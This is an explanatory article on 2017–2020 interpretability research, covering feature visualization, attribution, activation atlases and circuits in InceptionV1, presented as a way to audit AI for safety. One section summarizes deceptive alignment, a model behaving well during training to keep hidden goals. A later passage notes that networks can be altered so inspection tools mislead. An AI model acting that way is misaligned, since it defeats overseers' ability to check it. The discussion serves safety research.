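# Early interpretability as a safety strategy: auditing trained networks and microscope AI, 2017–2020

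## Why a trained network has to be inspected

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of researchers, most of them at Google Brain (a deep learning team at Google) and the AI company OpenAI, found ways to picture what individual neurons in an image-recognition network respond to, and then began tracing how those neurons connect. Several of them hoped this work would help make advanced AI safe. Their reasoning started from the fact that people train neural networks rather than write them.

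In ordinary software, a programmer creates each behavior on purpose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. With a neural network, engineers instead choose the overall structure, a set of examples and a measure of success. A learning algorithm then adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, until its outputs score well on that measure. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

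The engineers can read every number in the finished network, but they can't explain what the numbers do together, so they don't know in advance what the network has learned. This matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. The makers of critical ordinary software can review all the paths through the code, or even prove things about it formally. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* pointed out in 2019 that engineers had a much more limited ability to review a neural network in this way.

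### Inside an image classifier

Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and assign it one label from a fixed list. The input is a grid of numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Between the input and the output lies a stack of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation that outputs a single number, its activation. It takes the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

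$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Activity in the earlier neuron raises this neuron's activity if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The weights and constants are the numbers that training adjusts.

Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply the same neuron, with the same weights, to every patch of the picture. A neuron that responds to curves therefore does so wherever the curve is, and it has a separate activation for each position.

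At the far end the network produces one score for each label, the logit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that returns in the next section, suggests thinking of logits as the evidence for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photograph the logits 5 for "beagle", 3 for "teapot" and 1 for "wok". The probabilities are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the teapot logit drops to 0, the probability of "beagle" rises to 97.6%, though the evidence for a beagle hasn't changed. Researchers who want to know what counts in favor of a label therefore tend to work with logits.

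### ImageNet and InceptionV1

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, with more than 14 million images by August 2014. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people who say a model was trained on ImageNet usually mean the smaller 2012 version, which was made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers gathered the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people check them by hand. Each image has one of 1,000 labels.

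The list of labels is an odd one. More than 100 of them are breeds of dog, and a contestant's network had to tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found the result unsurprising: a network with a large number of neurons for dog-related features. (A feature, here, is a property of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear.)

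The network they studied won the competition's classification task in 2014. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, named it GoogLeNet in homage to an older network, LeNet, but the interpretability literature mostly calls it InceptionV1. It has about 6.8 million weights and constants, roughly a twelfth as many as the 2012 winner. The winning entry had an error rate of 6.67%, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among its five best guesses. That entry pooled seven networks and used 144 crops of each image. A single network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%, which is a fairer guide to the performance of the kind of network that interpretability researchers later studied.

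InceptionV1 has 22 layers with adjustable weights, most of them inside nine larger blocks. Researchers usually treat each block as one layer and label the blocks from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, just before the logits. Neurons in later layers respond to more complex features. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) gives the example of an early neuron that responds to a high-contrast vertical line and a later one that responds to a dog's ear.

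InceptionV1 was already several years old, but researchers had two reasons to study it. One was its size. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which the introduction to Distill's series on circuits calls a large number but one that a group effort could tackle. The other was that its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used InceptionV1 for this reason, but could not yet explain why its neurons were like this. A method that works on a network chosen for being easy to read may work less well on other networks.

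### How a proxy passes the test

Engineers check a network by holding back some of the labeled examples from training and measuring how often the network gets them right. An invented case shows what this test can miss.

A team wants a classifier that tells kettles from teapots. It collects 10,000 photographs from shopping and photo-sharing sites, half of each kind. In 97% of the kettle photographs, the kettle is on a stove. In 97% of the teapot photographs, the teapot is on a table with no stove in sight. The team sets aside 2,000 photographs at random and trains a network on the other 8,000. Stoves are big and look similar across kitchens, while spouts and handles vary a lot, so the network learns to rely on the stove. The stove is a proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended target in training and that the network now uses instead of the target.

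On the 2,000 held-back photographs this network scores about 97%. A different network that had learned the shapes of kettles and teapots, and made mistakes only on blurry pictures, could also score 97%, and the team could not tell the two apart by their scores. But the first network gets a teapot wrong every time a customer puts one on the stove. Adding 20,000 more test photographs from the same sites would only make the 97% more precise, since the new photographs contain the same pattern that misled the network. A test could expose the network's reliance on the stove, but only if someone already suspected it and photographed teapots on stoves. An inspector who could see which features feed the "kettle" logit would not need to guess that the stove was the problem.

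ImageNet has the same weakness. Its organizers collected new photographs for the test set and kept the labels secret, which stops contestants from training on the answers. But *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the organizers formed the test and validation sets by a process that closely followed the original one. Keeping the labels secret doesn't remove a proxy that both sets share. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka had raised the problem in *Inceptionism* (2015), asking "how do you check that the network has correctly learned the right features?"

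### Models with goals of their own

A kettle classifier with a bad proxy mislabels kettles, but the people who worried about advanced AI had in mind agents, systems that choose actions in the world in pursuit of a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward in these mazes, so training can't distinguish between the two goals. The paper's main concern is what it calls a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. The learning algorithm, not a programmer, shapes that objective. If the objective turns out to be reaching red things, then in a maze with blue doors the agent may plan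 its route competently and still end up at the wrong object.

Deceptive alignment is the worse version, in which a model with other goals behaves well in training so that training won't change those goals. The paper gives the example of a small grid where training rewards an agent for going to corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent gets five runs, and the learning algorithm can change it only after each of the first two. If the agent heads for B in a training run, the algorithm rewrites its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. This strategy makes sense only if the agent cares about what happens after its next update, knows roughly what training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end. Under those conditions, good behavior in testing is weak evidence about the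 model's goals, however varied the test examples are.

Hubinger and colleagues called their theoretical analysis speculative and said that image classifiers do not, in general, carry out this kind of search. So even a completely successful inspection of InceptionV1, an image classifier, would not have shown whether inspection can catch a deceptive model.

### People, places and dates

Chris Olah connects most of this work. He was a software engineering intern at Google in 2015, a research scientist at Google Brain by 2018, and at OpenAI by March 2019, where he led a group called the Clarity team. In 2018 he began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Gabriel Goh carried this further, and Nick Cammarata then traced much larger groups of connected neurons. Ludwig Schubert studied one family of neurons in detail and, with Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, helped build the software the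 team used. Carter was at Google when he worked on activation atlases and had moved to OpenAI by March 2020. *Zoom In*, the team's best-known statement of its program, has only six authors, all at OpenAI.

Most of their articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah had founded. Academic credit in machine learning went mainly to conference papers with record benchmark scores, and Distill was meant to give academic standing to explanations and visualizations, including interactive diagrams that can't be printed. Publishing there meant that much of the evidence appeared in a journal founded by one of the main authors, although an outside researcher, Phillip Isola, served as editor for the activation atlas article.

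Chris Olah's safety case for interpretability reached the public mostly through Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper on learned optimization. Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In November 2019 he published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the range of human abilities). He wrote it after much discussion with Olah, but warned that everything in it was his own interpretation. Olah asked him to add that colleagues had shaped Olah's thinking. Later writers often rely on Hubinger's summary for the views they credit to Olah from this period.

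The main publications came in this order:

- June 2015: Mordvintsev and colleagues post *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog, with dreamlike pictures that they made by running an image network in reverse. Google soon releases the code as DeepDream.
- November 2017: *Feature Visualization* appears in Distill and turns the technique on individual neurons.
- March 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* links those pictures to the network's decisions. In their announcement, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) call the result almost a kind of MRI for neural networks.
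- March 2019: Researchers at Google and OpenAI publish *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps what whole layers represent.
- June 2019: Hubinger and colleagues define mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment.
- November 2019: Hubinger publishes his account of Olah's views.
- March 2020: Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In* and open Distill's series on circuits, the small algorithms that they read from a network's weights.
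- May 2020: Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, sets inspection beside rival approaches and doubts that it would catch a deceptive model after training.

Two proposals for using interpretability recur in these texts. In auditing, people inspect a trained network for unintended content before they deploy it, and start again if they find something dangerous. In microscope AI, people train a model to predict, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, so the model never has to act.

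## How researchers saw what neurons respond to

Both proposals depend on finding out what the parts of a network respond to. One way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that such photographs are often ambiguous. If a neuron responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a tree branch, it could be responding to the bird or to the branch. Similarly, a neuron in the kettle classifier that responds to stoves would have kettles in nearly all of its top photographs, so an inspector could easily mistake it for a kettle neuron.

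### Making a picture from noise

Feature visualization gets around this by having a computer make the image. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2009. It resembles training, except that the algorithm adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

The process starts from an image of random noise. The network computes the activation $a$ of the chosen neuron, and the computer then works out the gradient, which gives, for every color value of every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

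$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the step size.

The researcher can choose to maximize a neuron at one position in the image, the same neuron at all positions at once, which researchers call a channel, or the score for a label. For labels, *Feature Visualization* recommends the logit over the probability, because a probability can rise without any new evidence for the label, as it did for "beagle". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who wrote the article, gave another possible explanation, which is that the softmax is harder to optimize through.

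They also argued that this method can show what causes a neuron to respond, whereas photographs show only what tends to be present when it responds. The image starts as noise, and the algorithm makes only changes that raise the neuron's activation. If a neuron responds to birds but not to the branches they often sit on, adding a branch doesn't raise the activation, so no branch should appear.

In practice, the plain procedure produces fine, meaningless patterns instead of a bird. These patterns activate the neuron strongly, but they don't occur in photographs, so they are little help in understanding how the network handles photographs. They seem to be closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a network mislabels them (a school bus as an "ostrich", for instance).

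Researchers therefore restrict what the algorithm can draw, which they call regularization. One approach is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at every step, though this also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. In the strongest approach, researchers train a second network to generate realistic images and search only among those. The results look the most like photographs, but it's unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. A strong enough restriction also brings back the problem of the bird and the branch, since a generator trained mostly on pictures of birds on branches may draw both.

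The 2017 article took a middle course, without a generator, and ran 2,560 steps for each image. At every step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which slowed the growth of fine patterns. The resulting pictures were much clearer, but they depend on these choices as well as on the neuron, which somewhat weakens the causal argument.

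A single picture can also mislead by showing only part of what a neuron responds to. The picture generated for one neuron in layer mixed4a showed the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures together, adding a term to the objective that made them differ. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. However, the added term can introduce unrelated details just to make the pictures different.

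For some neurons, the varied pictures had no common theme. One neuron produced cats, foxes and cars. Because of these "polysemantic" neurons, researchers considered that single neurons might be the wrong thing to study. They could use the same procedure to make pictures for a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. They said they had almost no idea how to pick out the meaningful directions.

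### Which neurons contributed to a decision

Suppose feature visualization has identified a neuron that responds to floppy ears. This doesn't tell an inspector whether the neuron had anything to do with the label "Labrador retriever" on a particular photograph. Attribution methods try to estimate that. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used a simple one, which multiplies the activation of a neuron by the gradient of the logit:

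$$A_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the gradient is the rate at which the logit $z_k$ rises as that activation rises. A neuron gets zero if it is inactive or if it has no effect on the logit.

Suppose the kettle classifier labels a photograph "kettle", and three of its hidden neurons have these values:

| Neuron responds to | Activation | Gradient of the "kettle" logit | Attribution |
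|---|---|---|---|
| Stoves | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Spouts | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tablecloths | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The stove neuron gives the label most of its support.

The formula is limited because a gradient describes only small changes. Multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that the logit would keep falling at the same rate until the neuron was off. This assumption is correct between InceptionV1's last block and its logits, because the relation there is linear. It may not hold for earlier layers, because neurons with thresholds lie between them and the logits.

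A later neuron might compute $\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 - 5)$ and add its output directly to the "kettle" logit. If a stove neuron has activation $a_1 = 4$ and a flame neuron has $a_2 = 3$, the output is 2. Both gradients are 1, so the attributions are 4 and 3. They add up to 7, although the later neuron adds only 2 to the logit. Switching off the stove neuron would lower the logit by 2, half its attribution.

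*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* noted that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, and considered whether the whole idea might be flawed. Its seven authors thought attribution between neighboring layers was sound. Over longer distances, attribution from high-level features to the output was, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, but they gave no measurements.

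The article's other contribution was the semantic dictionary, which makes a layer's activations readable. At each position in a photograph, a layer of InceptionV1 has several hundred activations. The dictionary sorts them by size and pairs each with its neuron's feature visualization. For one position on the Labrador, an inspector might see visualizations of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur.

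The researchers used pictures instead of words, which lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear neurons, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them. But the dictionary is reliable only if its pictures accurately show what the neurons respond to. It also assumes that a neuron means roughly the same thing in every photograph, an assumption the article listed as one of its two main concerns about trust.

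Combining the dictionary with attribution shows which features supported a label, but it gives a separate number for each neuron at each position, tens of thousands in all, which is too many to read. Adding up the attributions at each position shows where the evidence is, but not which neurons responded to it. Adding them up for each channel has the opposite problem. The article's compromise was to group neurons that tend to be active together, using a technique called matrix factorization. The groups have to be worked out again for each photograph.

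### Mapping a whole layer

An inspector can't go through a million photographs this way. The activation atlas gives an overview of one layer across many images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how to build one:

1. Run one million photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network, up to the chosen layer.
2. For each photograph, pick one position at random, away from the edges, and record the activations of all the neurons there. This gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers each.
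3. Use UMAP, an algorithm that lays out complex data on a flat surface, to turn each list into a point. Similar lists end up near each other.
4. Draw a grid over the points and average all the lists within each cell.
5. Use feature visualization to make a picture for each average.

In the last step the target is a whole list of activations, $v$, and not a single neuron. The usual objective is the dot product $h \cdot v$, where $h$ is the list of activations that the picture produces. A picture can score well on this by producing very strong activations in the wrong proportions. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and lower when they differ. Doing this $n$ times gives

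$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^n}$$

Suppose there are only two neurons and the target is $v = (3, 4)$. One picture produces $(3, 4)$, and its dot product with the target is 25. Another produces $(0, 7)$, which doesn't activate the first neuron but scores higher on the plain objective, with a dot product of 28. Its cosine similarity to the target is only 0.8, so with $n = 1$ its score falls to 22.4, while the first picture's score stays at 25.

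Each cell is also labeled with the class whose logit its activations support most on average, according to the attribution formula above. These labels are fairly arbitrary in early layers, because a simple texture is poor evidence for any class.

The atlas for mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, has animal heads in the top left corner. Fur and backs are below them, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and water. Lettering and people are on the other side. The arrangement comes from the network's activations and UMAP's layout, without anyone sorting the images into groups. Carter and colleagues also used atlases to find errors in InceptionV1, which a later section describes.

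The article describes many limitations of the atlas, several of which matter for auditing. An atlas contains only activations that the sampled photographs produced, so it misses any feature that none of them triggers. A rare feature can also disappear in the averaging. If one unusual list of activations falls into a cell with 999 ordinary ones, it makes up only a thousandth of the average. The atlas also doesn't show how its parts might combine in a new image, and a layer's neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways.

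The result also depends on settings, including the layout algorithm and the size of the grid cells. Carter and colleagues tried standard clustering methods instead of a grid, which would have ensured that each picture stood for activations close to ones the network really produces. Averaging over a grid cell doesn't guarantee this. They preferred the grid partly because its pictures looked better and were easier to interpret, and partly because it allows zooming. There is also no useful way to compare the atlases of two slightly different models, so an overseer who had approved one version of a network couldn't use atlases to see what had changed in the next.

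### Testing attribution with scrambled networks

A method can produce convincing pictures from which an inspector learns nothing about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to check for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps, the most common form of attribution, highlight the pixels of a photograph that supposedly mattered most for its label.

In their first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block, starting at the output. For Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, this took 17 stages. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a lot as the learned weights are replaced. In the second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. This network could only memorize the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should look different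 from those of a properly trained network.

The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. The maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network. A person looking at a neat outline of a bird could easily believe that it explained the label "bird".

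With methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized, because these methods multiply by the photograph itself. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomization began, which an inspector judging by eye could miss.

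The formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is also a product, with a hidden layer's activations instead of the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test that version, but it could have a similar problem. Even if the gradients are meaningless, strongly active neurons will tend to be high on the list, and their pictures will tend to match the photograph. But the atlas article describes its own version of the formula as similar to Grad-CAM, which passed the tests.

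Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argued that a method can fail the weight test for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and cited evidence that results vary with the task and the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless in practice. Even so, the tests gave researchers a clear reason not to judge an attribution method by how sensible its maps look.

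### Testing whether the pictures help people

If people can learn what a neuron responds to by studying its feature visualizations, they should be able to predict the neuron's behavior. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the channel strongly. In some rounds the reference images were feature visualizations made with the 2017 method, and in others they were ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. The first experiment had 10 participants and covered 45 channels.

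With feature visualizations, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap under the same conditions, 72% with visualizations and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than people without a background in the field. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the researchers had picked for clarity than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, though critics had suspected that published visualizations were unusually clear.

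So the pictures contained information, but photographs contained more. The experiment couldn't test the main argument for feature visualization, though, because the new photographs came from the same collection as the reference photographs. Things that usually appeared together in one set also did in the other. Someone who mistook a stove neuron for a kettle neuron would still pick the right photograph most of the time, since it would show a kettle on a stove.

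Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that tested the causal claim more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other kept it as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. For example, if a channel responds to birds, covering the bird in a photograph should lower the activation more than covering the branch it sits on.

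The researchers recruited 323 people online and also did the task themselves. People were right 60% of the time without any reference images and 68% with feature visualizations. They scored 66% or 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or photographs with everything blurred except the key patch. The differences between these conditions weren't significant. A simple rule of choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area, without using reference images, was right 63% of the time.

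In this task, a square of fixed size often covers the important part of an image only roughly, and scores varied a lot from channel to channel. Feature visualizations may still isolate causes, but if they do, people got little practical benefit from it, and ordinary photographs helped them just as much.

### How much a strongest response can tell

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how the network itself processes visualizations, without using human participants. They made visualizations for InceptionV1's class labels, fed them back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. A score of 1 meant that a "cat" visualization was as similar to cat photographs as cat photographs are to one another, and a score of 0 meant that it was only as similar to them as photographs of some other class.

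The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualization and the photographs both end up producing strong evidence for "cat", but they activate largely different neurons before that. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, which respond to details such as texture. But Geirhos and colleagues argued that the middle layers should match, because their neurons respond to parts of objects. They tested only pictures made for the final labels, so the result may not apply to pictures made for hidden neurons, which the work on circuits mostly relies on.

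They also proved a more general result. A feature visualization approximates the input that activates a neuron most. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum activation of 10 on the same image of fur and their minimum of 0 on a black image, but a brown spoon activates one at 9 and the other at 0. Their visualizations are identical, so an inspector could not tell from them which neuron responds to the spoon.

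The theorem shows that no rule for predicting a neuron's activations from its highest and lowest points can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. For any such rule, there is a function with the same two points on which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the function's range. This holds even for the kind of functions that neural networks compute. Better guarantees require already knowing a lot about the function, for example that it changes very slowly from one input to the next.

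This result describes the worst case. Visualizations seem to be more reliable for most neurons in InceptionV1, since the participants in Borowski's experiments could not otherwise have reached 82%. But an overseer who needs a guarantee can't count on that. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show arbitrary images while it classifies photographs almost as before. They recommended using feature visualization to form hypotheses about a network but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including the use of real photographs.

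Researchers still use the technique. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied the 2017 method to directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". Its objective, like the atlas's, gives weight to the angle. *VITAL* (2025) tested a newer way to make the pictures with 58 participants, who found its images considerably easier to understand than those from other visualization methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the task with covered photographs to compare the 2017 method with a newer one, MACO, on three networks.

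Some recent experiments show people synthetic pictures and photographs together instead of comparing the two. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants see a feature's visualization, the photographs that activate it most, and heatmaps of where it responds. They then either describe the feature in their own words or click where they expect it to appear in a new image.

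## How researchers read algorithms from weights

Feature visualizations and photographs suggest what a neuron responds to. Its weights provide a separate check, because they determine how its activation depends on the layer before. But a weight of 0.3 between two neurons tells an inspector nothing until somebody knows what each of them responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed working through InceptionV1 at this level of detail, and they rested the project on three claims:

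1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, often to single neurons, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

The team called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought their project could continue even if universality proved false, but researchers would then have to start again with each new network and could study only a few important ones.

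### Ten neurons that detect curves

The best evidence concerns ten neurons in the early layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each has its own preferred orientation. Curves made a good test case because researchers already agreed that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they had neurons for ears or faces. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

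1. Feature visualization produces curves.
2. The photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. Computer-drawn curves activate it too, while straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
4. When researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
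5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. A person who sets the weights by hand, following this explanation, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) worked through the first four in detail, mostly on a neuron called 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. They tested this using attribution from the previous layer, which is exact because the relation is linear up to the threshold. Visualizations of these contributions showed that the neuron was responding to curves in the images.

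Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated neuron 3b:379. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation, and images without a curve. When the neuron was strongly active, the image nearly always had a suitable curve. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and he could see no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

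Whether this matters depends on how much the weak activations affect the rest of the network. As a rough measure, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 in 10% of cases and 50 in 0.1% of cases. The weak activations add 0.1 to the neuron's average output and the strong ones add 0.05, so the strong ones make up a third of the total despite being a hundred times rarer. For neuron 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

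Cammarata and colleagues thought the remaining 45% was probably labeling errors and noise. When they looked at the attribution, they found faint curves in many of the images that had no visible curve. They may be right, but the hand labels were supposed to be an independent check on the neuron, and here the neuron's own response was the reason for correcting the labels.

Drawings let the researchers vary one property at a time. Some simple curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Color and brightness made little difference. Angles had a weaker effect than curves, but the effect grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

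This is strong evidence that the neurons mainly detect curves, although it can't rule out that something else occasionally activates them. The team spent months on the curve neurons instead of the week they had expected, though they said that the main function of a family of neurons is usually clear at a glance.

### How the weights build a curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before, mixed3a. Each takes input from a 5×5 grid of positions, so 25 weights connect it to any one earlier neuron. Olah and colleagues found that when an early and a later detector share an orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, with zeros and small negative weights around it. An invented example for an arch looks like this:

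$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the later neuron's constant is −5. If an arch runs through the picture and the early detector has an activation of 1 at all seven positions with positive weights, the sum is 8, and adding the constant gives the later neuron an activation of 3. If the picture contains only a short piece of curve at the top center, the sum is 2 and the neuron stays off. It also stays off for a repeating texture that activates the early detector at all 25 positions, because the negative weights bring the sum down to 4. The later neuron therefore responds only when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one, each roughly tangent to it.

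A real curve detector adds up many such grids. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the activation. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one of the ten neurons to the next. The researchers call this equivariance, and it saves a lot of work because anyone who understands one of these neurons more or less understands them all.

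The grids are a simplification. InceptionV1 condenses the earlier layer into fewer channels, applies a threshold, and then applies the 5×5 weights. To get a single grid for each pair of neurons, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the threshold in between. They also didn't understand the role of many small weights.

The seventh argument is the hardest test because it requires an explanation complete enough to build from. Chris Olah wrote a small Python program that set a network's weights according to the team's understanding, without copying them from InceptionV1. Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), give the network's size as hundreds of neurons over five layers. Edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into early curve detectors, and the line and early curve detectors together form the final curve detectors.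 In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues compared the hand-built neurons with InceptionV1's on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations.

The artificial neurons handled different colors and textures less well than the original neurons, so the team had found the main algorithm but not everything the originals do. Even so, few explanations of any part of a neural network have passed a test this demanding.

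### Dog heads and cars

Higher up in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues described a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. It has one set of neurons for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, rather than responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Over three layers, each set has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the difference between them. Neurons in the last layer then respond to heads facing either direction. Neurons within each set also depend on how parts are arranged. For instance, a neuron for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck.

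Olah reported that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is good evidence that the circuit does what the team thought, since their explanation predicts this error. But the slides give no error rates, and more direct connections from the parts of a head to the later head detectors bypass the left and right sets. The team had no hand-built version of this circuit to compare with the original. Drawing test images is also much harder for dog heads than for curves, because dog heads require a 3D model.

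Other researchers tried to measure circuits for whole categories by cutting away connections. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on a test of how well a circuit can stand in for a category's output. This suggests that high-level circuits can be fairly small. However, the score often rose above the full network's as pruning continued, with a median peak of 188% of the original. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, which pruning removes. If so, a pruned circuit may be easier to study partly because it behaves differently from the original. Researchers would still have to work out what the remaining connections do.

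The third circuit in *Zoom In* starts with a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars. It responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own as one would expect.

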